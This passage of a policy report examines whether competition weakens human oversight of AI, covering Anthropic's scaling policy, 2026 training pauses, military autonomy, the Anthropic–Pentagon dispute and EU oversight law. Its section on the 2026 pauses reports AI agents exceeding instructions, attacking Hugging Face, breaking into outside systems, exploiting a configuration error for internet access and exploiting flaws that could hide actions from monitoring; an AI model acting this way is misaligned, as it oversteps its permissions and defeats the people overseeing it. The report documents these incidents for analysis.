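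Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this pledge on February 24, 2026. It has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning behind such a condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, it loses its influence and less careful developers set the pace.

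Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Some of the later changes added outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to request external reviews of its risk reports since April. But a critic in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive", and that seems right. A promise to stop is most useful when a developer has the most to lose by stopping, as it does in a close race.

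This is direct evidence that competition can weaken a commitment to oversight. It is weaker evidence that careful firms lose to competitors, because Anthropic changed a promise about its future conduct without first having paused and lost customers.

### The pauses of 2026

Five months after Anthropic changed its policy, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI halted development after the attack and again in September. It announced the second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

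The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

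OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to restart. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In August, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In November, it announced a longer delay, moving the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario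 Amodei wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend.

Amodei said no incident at Anthropic had caused this delay, but he had named the Hugging Face attack in September as one of two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down, so a rival's accident may have influenced him. Anthropic delayed the model nine months after giving itself more freedom not to delay models. A company can keep more oversight than its written policy requires, but outsiders cannot rely on it to do so.

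### Did pausing cost them business?

No available figures show that either company lost customers or revenue because it paused. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Investors could already have known about the delay, which Anthropic had put at more than a month in its filing for the listing, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

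The shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

These figures cannot show how much a pause hurts a company in the long run. Customers pay for models already on sale, and both companies kept selling theirs. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its listing. A delay in training would hurt a company later, if its next model arrived after a rival's better one.

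Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reports. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay. OpenAI had also lost time to its own pauses, so Anthropic loses less ground to its main rival.

Most of the evidence of sacrifice comes from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which he said that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports that he also called the delayed launches costly. He gave no dollar figure in these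 statements, and nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original training schedule. The investor filing is somewhat better evidence than the essays, because a false statement there carries legal risk.

### Amodei's case for coordination

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts much of the claim about competition, writing that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a developer who slows down alone would sacrifice some.

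Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first by itself. In that step, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei says that some forms of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones such as China's.

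Other AI executives welcomed the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

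Anthropic's waiting periods give a rough idea of how much competition matters. After training a model that advances the field, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic therefore accepts a much shorter wait alone than it would if its rivals had to wait too. Competition may not explain the whole difference, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and expects the danger to grow as AI becomes able to build its own successors.

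Amodei also thinks competition can make companies more careful. In the November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so the risk of losing them could give companies a reason to be careful even if customers never notice carelessness. The evidence for this is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a safety practice because they think it will help them get hired.

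Mowshowitz also reports that the developers are not giving the evaluators the full access they promised. He thinks they are withholding it partly to protect intellectual property, which a company has more reason to guard when its rivals are close behind. If he is right, competition is limiting outside oversight even at companies that volunteered for it.

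## Armed forces and the companies that supply them

Unlike most public agencies, armed forces have rivals that can destroy them, such as an enemy with faster weapons. If a tax office has staff check every automated decision, taxpayers may wait longer, but they cannot switch to another office. An agency without rivals might still drop its reviewers to save money, or pressure them through a payment formula, as in Medicare's pilot.

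Military competition gives much less feedback than a market does. Wars between well-matched armies are rare, and a defeat has many causes, so an army seldom learns whether requiring human approval made it lose a battle. It is more likely to copy a weapon it fears a rival is building. Human oversight could therefore disappear from many armies before any of them has lost a war by keeping it.

### Speed and control

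In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the argument of Kulveit and colleagues to armed forces. They expect military leaders to conclude that AI systems should replace human operators because the systems are faster and possibly cheaper. Refusing to adopt AI might even look irresponsible. Military operations would then become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully.

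The argument is strongest for defense against missiles. Suppose a ship detects ten missiles 20 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters a second. They will arrive in about 67 seconds, so an officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only six. For decades, navies have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically while the crew monitors them, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". But planning an air strike can take hours or days, so a few minutes of review adds little delay.

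The usual reply is that commanders want weapons they can predict and control, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill their own troops or start a war. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose job was to report incoming missiles to his superiors. In September 1983, a computer and satellite system detected what looked like five American missiles. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A mistake could have led to nuclear war, so L in the first section's inequality was large enough to justify almost any delay.

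Petrov was useful because he disobeyed procedure. An officer who has to confirm whatever the computer reports provides oversight in name only. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that military AI systems will allow people to disobey as Petrov did.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has added a second reason to remove the operator, which is jamming. Most small attack drones send video to a pilot by radio. Electronic jamming can break that link, and so can hills and buildings as the drone descends. Software can then take over for the last part of the flight:

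1. The pilot finds a target on the screen and selects it.
2. The software locks on to the target's image.
3. The drone steers itself to the target, even if the radio link fails.

Independent researchers have documented the use of this kind of guidance in combat. A person still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack once the link is lost. Suppose four drones in ten hit their targets without the guidance and eight in ten do with it. An army that refused to use it would need twice as many drones for the same number of hits, so it would be under strong pressure to give up control of the last few seconds.

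Manufacturers claim much more, including drones that search an area and choose targets by themselves, and swarms that divide up targets. Researchers have not confirmed that either side routinely uses drones this way. Video of a strike rarely shows whether a pilot or software selected the target.

Armies can sometimes keep human control of a drone despite jamming. Both sides fly drones that trail a long fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot can steer until impact. Armies have therefore responded to jamming both by automating the end of the flight and by protecting the operator's connection.

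### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*). The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. Appropriate judgment can mean that a person approves each shot or decides beforehand where and for how long a weapon may attack on its own.

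The directive requires senior officials to review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before use. If such a weapon cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, so the review is easiest to remove when competition is most intense.

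In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The update was due on September 3, but no new text appears to be public. The memorandum uses a version of the competition claim to justify faster adoption of AI, asserting that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a human on the loop would satisfy the requirement.

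The Pentagon has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command is evidence of investment, but it doesn't show how much human judgment the weapons will require. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

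### Talks at the United Nations

An agreement between states could remove the advantage of dropping human control, as a shared legal duty can for companies. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, mainly under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia voting against. The treaty's expert group has a mandate until the end of 2026, and the group began that year without an agreed text for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

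Checking compliance would also be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval. A country could keep the approval step during an inspection and remove it afterwards with a software update.

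### Anthropic's two limits

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War) is a rare direct test of whether a supplier loses business when it insists on human control. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

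That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

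The Pentagon held that a private company should not restrict lawful military action. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war.

The California court found no support for that warning. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see how the military uses it. This also made Anthropic's limits weak oversight, because the company might never have found out if the Pentagon had accepted them and then broken them.

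### The government's response

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He told its representatives that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. On February 27, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even outside their defense work. He then formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

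The work went to Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day the government broke with Anthropic. By May 1, the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

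In June, the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy in a memorandum, NSPM-11. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict AI the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI. The policy removes oversight by suppliers but lets commanders decide how much human control to keep.

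Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and the results conflicted.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
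| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No; it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
| Practical effect | Blocks Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work |

The appeals court's majority focused on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law covered sabotage and similar manipulation, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

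On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's models were "definitely" supply-chain risks, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader set of restrictions than the two limits the California court described.

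### How much business did Anthropic lose?

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, but the direct loss was small. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) in February. By May the run rate had passed $47 billion.

The indirect losses could have been much larger. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but this was the company's own estimate in a lawsuit where it had reason to stress the harm. Harris and Cho report that some defense contractors did stop using Claude. Even a loss of $2 billion a year would have been about 4% of the May run rate. Anthropic's revenue kept growing during the dispute, though it might have grown faster without it.

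The dispute may also have won Anthropic customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the government's announcement, and some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. In October, Anthropic agreed on a new discount for civilian government bodies, about 500 of which use Claude by the company's count, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Part of that business depended on a court ruling, because the federal government's purchasing agency had removed Anthropic from its contract lists and restored it only after the California judge blocked the ban in March.

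The case supports the claim that competition strips away human oversight, within the military market. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons, and rivals that accepted the Pentagon's terms took the work. By September, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to the Pentagon's technology chief. Anthropic survived because it had many other customers, but its limits no longer applied to the work it lost. A start-up that earned 80% of its revenue from the Pentagon would probably have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or close.

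But much of the pressure on Anthropic came from government punishment rather than competition. The California judge said the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier, as any customer is, and had written in March that it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Instead, the government tried to punish Anthropic by telling contractors to cut all ties with it, which no rival could do. The Pentagon also objected to a supplier setting any limits at all, and did not show that Anthropic's limits had caused it to lose a battle or fall behind an enemy.

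### What secrecy hides

Public records show very little of this market. Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic in the federal spending database, a State Department award of $18,960. The much larger Pentagon agreement was not listed. The 90% figure comes from a Pentagon official, and outsiders cannot check it. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, so the written policy is partly secret.

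The military kept using Claude during the war with Iran after negotiations failed, but the public doesn't know which decisions it influenced or how often people overruled it. The published terms also don't show whether AI from any of Anthropic's replacements selects targets without human approval. To test whether competition strips human oversight in war, researchers would need hit rates, losses and mistaken attacks for comparable units with and without human approval. Armies have good reason to keep those figures secret, because an enemy could use them to find out which weapons to jam.

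## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and other legal duties of human oversight

Most of the legal duties described so far, such as the American laws on insurance denials and the rules for firms that trade by algorithm, cover a single industry. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI used in hiring, credit, education, policing and many other areas. It became law in August 2024, but no company has to comply with it before December 2027.

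### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides the duties of human oversight between a provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a loan-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the provision, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

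- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

At the bank, a loan officer might need to know that the software's training data included very few self-employed applicants. She would also need to see what lowered an applicant's score and be able to approve the loan anyway.

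None of this requires her to look at every application. The bank could let the software decide while she monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong, an arrangement called "human on the loop".

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them independently catches 40% of false matches, together they catch 64%, but only 40% if the second person accepts the first one's answer.

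This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, so the strictest oversight in the Act may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

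### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

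These duties rule out some forms of nominal oversight. If a bank forbids its loan officers to overrule the software, they clearly lack the authority that Article 26 requires. But the article leaves the deployer free to organize its own staff and sets no minimum time for a review. A bank could train its loan officers well and still give each of them 400 applications a day, which leaves 72 seconds per application in an eight-hour shift. The required "support" arguably includes enough time for each review, but the article isn't explicit about this.

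Teams at some companies point to an organizational chart and assume it proves they have human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Regulators will have to decide what proof to accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are easy to carry out but may pass oversight that doesn't work, with experiments that measure whether overseers are effective. At the bank, an inspector could slip 100 applications with known errors into the officers' queue and count how many they correct. This would measure the share of errors caught, which is d in the first section's inequality, but the inspector might have to repeat the test whenever the software or the workload changed.

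The Act's penalties could give companies more reason to document oversight than to make it work. A provider or deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, the authorities consider how many people the breach affected and how much harm they suffered, so a bank that wrongly refused thousands of customers could pay more. But the authorities must first find a breach, and if inspectors only read documents, a company can avoid the fine by keeping good records even if its oversight doesn't work.

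### Which uses count as high-risk

An AI system can count as high-risk because of its field of use. Annex III of the Act lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration and border control, courts and elections, and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits. AI in a product such as a lift, a toy or a medical device can also be high-risk if it affects safety and EU law already requires an outside body to check the product.

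A provider can avoid the high-risk label for a system in a listed field if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Software that only sorts documents for a loan officer could qualify for this exemption, unless it profiles the applicants.

Most of the industries covered so far fall outside Article 14. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Annex III does not list share trading, content moderation or customer service. It lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of home and motor claims. Other EU laws, including the trading rules and the Digital Services Act, fill part of this gap.

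The Act applies to companies outside Europe if people use their system's output in the EU. An American supplier of hiring software therefore cannot undercut a European one in the EU by leaving out the human override. It can do so in countries without a similar law, where a European supplier that sells one design in every market might still be at a disadvantage.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

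In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026).

Lawmakers changed when the duties in Articles 14 and 26 start and which systems they cover, but not the wording of either article. The regulation's list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17, and later from Article 25 to Article 27.

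| Subject | Change | Effect on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Start moves from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| AI in products, such as lifts and toys | Start moves from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 | Delayed by 12 months |
| Systems already on sale when the duties start | Exempt unless their design changes significantly; the later start lets more systems qualify | Narrowed |
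| Products under other EU safety laws | The Commission can limit Article 14 where those laws protect people at least as well | May be narrowed |
| Machinery | Moves to the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements | Moved to another law |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must support it but need not guarantee any particular level | Weakened |

The exemption for existing systems could matter more than the delay. If a supplier sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without the features that Article 14 requires, while a rival that launches in January 2028 must build them in. The law would then favor the older product as long as its design stayed the same. AI companies update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on what regulators consider a significant change. Systems intended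 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### What the delay shows about competition

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union attributed the new dates to delays in the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Applying the rules on the original dates could therefore have made compliance much more expensive.

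The Commission also had an economic motive. It proposed the AI changes as part of an effort to boost Europe's competitiveness, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029 from the whole package. Both explanations may be right, and the published reasons don't show whether the EU would have kept the original date if the standards had been ready.

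Lawmakers' decision to postpone Article 14 but keep its wording is weak evidence for or against the competition claim. A supporter of the claim could point out that they postponed the duty days before anyone had to comply. An opponent could reply that they reopened the Act to reduce costs and still kept the article word for word. But keeping a rule is easy while nobody has to follow it. A company that dislikes Article 14 had little reason to fight over its wording in 2026 if a delay was on offer, and it can lobby again before December 2027.

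No company has yet had to choose between paying for the required overseers and breaking the law, so there are no cases showing whether firms that comply with Article 14 lose customers or do well. A second delay after the standards were ready, or several years of enforcement without a repeal, would be better evidence.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, predates the AI Act and has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan.

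The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. If an organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the result.

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule this way, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have left responsibility for the decision to the lender, which could have said that it didn't know how the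 score was calculated.

Under the ruling, a company cannot always avoid Article 22 by adding a human step after a decisive score. But the ruling doesn't set how often a loan officer must depart from the score to no longer be drawing strongly on it.

### Attempts to loosen Article 22

The Commission tried to loosen Article 22 in the data half of the Digital Omnibus. Under its proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A small lender with 50 applications a day would no longer need to explain why its staff couldn't read them. Applicants would keep the right to demand human intervention afterwards, so human involvement would move from the original decision to the appeal.

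Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* quotes "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness" as the stated reason for the data package. Critics of the GDPR cite estimates that it reduced smaller firms' profits by about 8.5% on average, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. Even if the estimates are right, they cover the whole law, including its rules on consent, record-keeping and data breaches, so they don't isolate the cost of Article 22.

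National governments resisted the Commission's change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that the change had disappeared from an early draft by the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries of that position in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* list changes to research, cookies and data breaches but none to Article 22, so the Commission's change is probably still absent from the Council's text.

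It could still come back. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Employers are also unhappy with the Council. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, says governments are backing away from simplifying the GDPR.

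The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but has since loosened those on automated decisions. Since February 2026, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organizations make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organizations must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

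The British law is clearer than the GDPR about human review in name only. It treats a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, so a quick signature shouldn't count. Ministers promoted the bill as worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but that estimate also covered digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables.

Concerns about competitiveness have so far led the EU to delay Article 14 and narrow its reach, and Britain to remove most of its general restriction on fully automated decisions. People still have the right to ask for a human to review a decision afterwards. Competition can therefore weaken oversight through changes in the law, but a government's worry about competitiveness is not evidence that any company lost business by keeping its reviewers. Article 22 has applied for eight years, and no published study seems to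 have compared the market shares of firms that followed it strictly with those of other firms.

### Do required overseers catch mistakes?

The case for all these laws is weaker if the human overseers they require don't improve decisions. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that requiring an overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility for it.

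Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review each agency's case. Article 14 requires providers to design for effective oversight but does not specify an experiment that would prove the oversight is effective.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct answer about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46% of the time.

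The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. For each comparison, they calculated an effect size:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of whichever did better alone) ÷ standard deviation

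The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. If it is 10 points on a test, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone.

| Comparison | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
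| The same, in tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |

Two of the experiments show how this happens. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People weren't good enough at spotting fakes to know when to overrule the AI. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

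The −0.54 figure matters most for the competition claim. It means that when AI does a task better than people, giving people the final say tends to make the results worse. In the inequality, the loss from overriding correct decisions, which is part of w, then exceeds the value of catching errors. A firm would have reason to drop the reviewer even if the reviewer worked for free, and its customers might benefit.

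But the oversight in these experiments differs from the oversight in Article 14. In a typical experiment, a person saw the AI's advice on every case and then gave the final answer. An overseer who only watches for breakdowns and stops the system once a year would hardly affect an average score, yet could prevent the year's worst harm. The meta-analysis also doesn't account for who is harmed by the errors it counts.

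### Experiments since the meta-analysis

Later experiments give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias prevents it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, while those given sound advice scored about 85%. The study was small, but the doctors had more preparation than many overseers are likely to get.

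Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), working with the European Commission's science service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, they asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which training them to understand the software would not change.

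Oversight can work when people have information that the software lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They could hear what callers said and look up a family's records, so they had grounds to disagree with a score.

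Choosing which cases people review also helps. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, software assessed each breast scan and sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal in Europe. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 29% more cancers detected in the software group, with 44% less reading work. The trial shows that a health service can cut human review and get better results without pressure from a rival, though it did not test leaving any scans unread by a person.

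### Accountability and appeal

Defenders of human oversight reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. A rejected borrower may want to explain that the debt on her record belongs to someone else with the same name. A court may need to ask a responsible person why the bank refused her. On this view, she is entitled to a hearing even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the bank's staff.

This argument supports Article 22, which gives people a right to contest decisions, better than it supports Article 14, whose stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer who doesn't reduce those risks fails by the Act's own standard. Green's criticism also applies, because an employee who formally approves decisions but cannot really control them may be blamed for software that someone else designed and bought.

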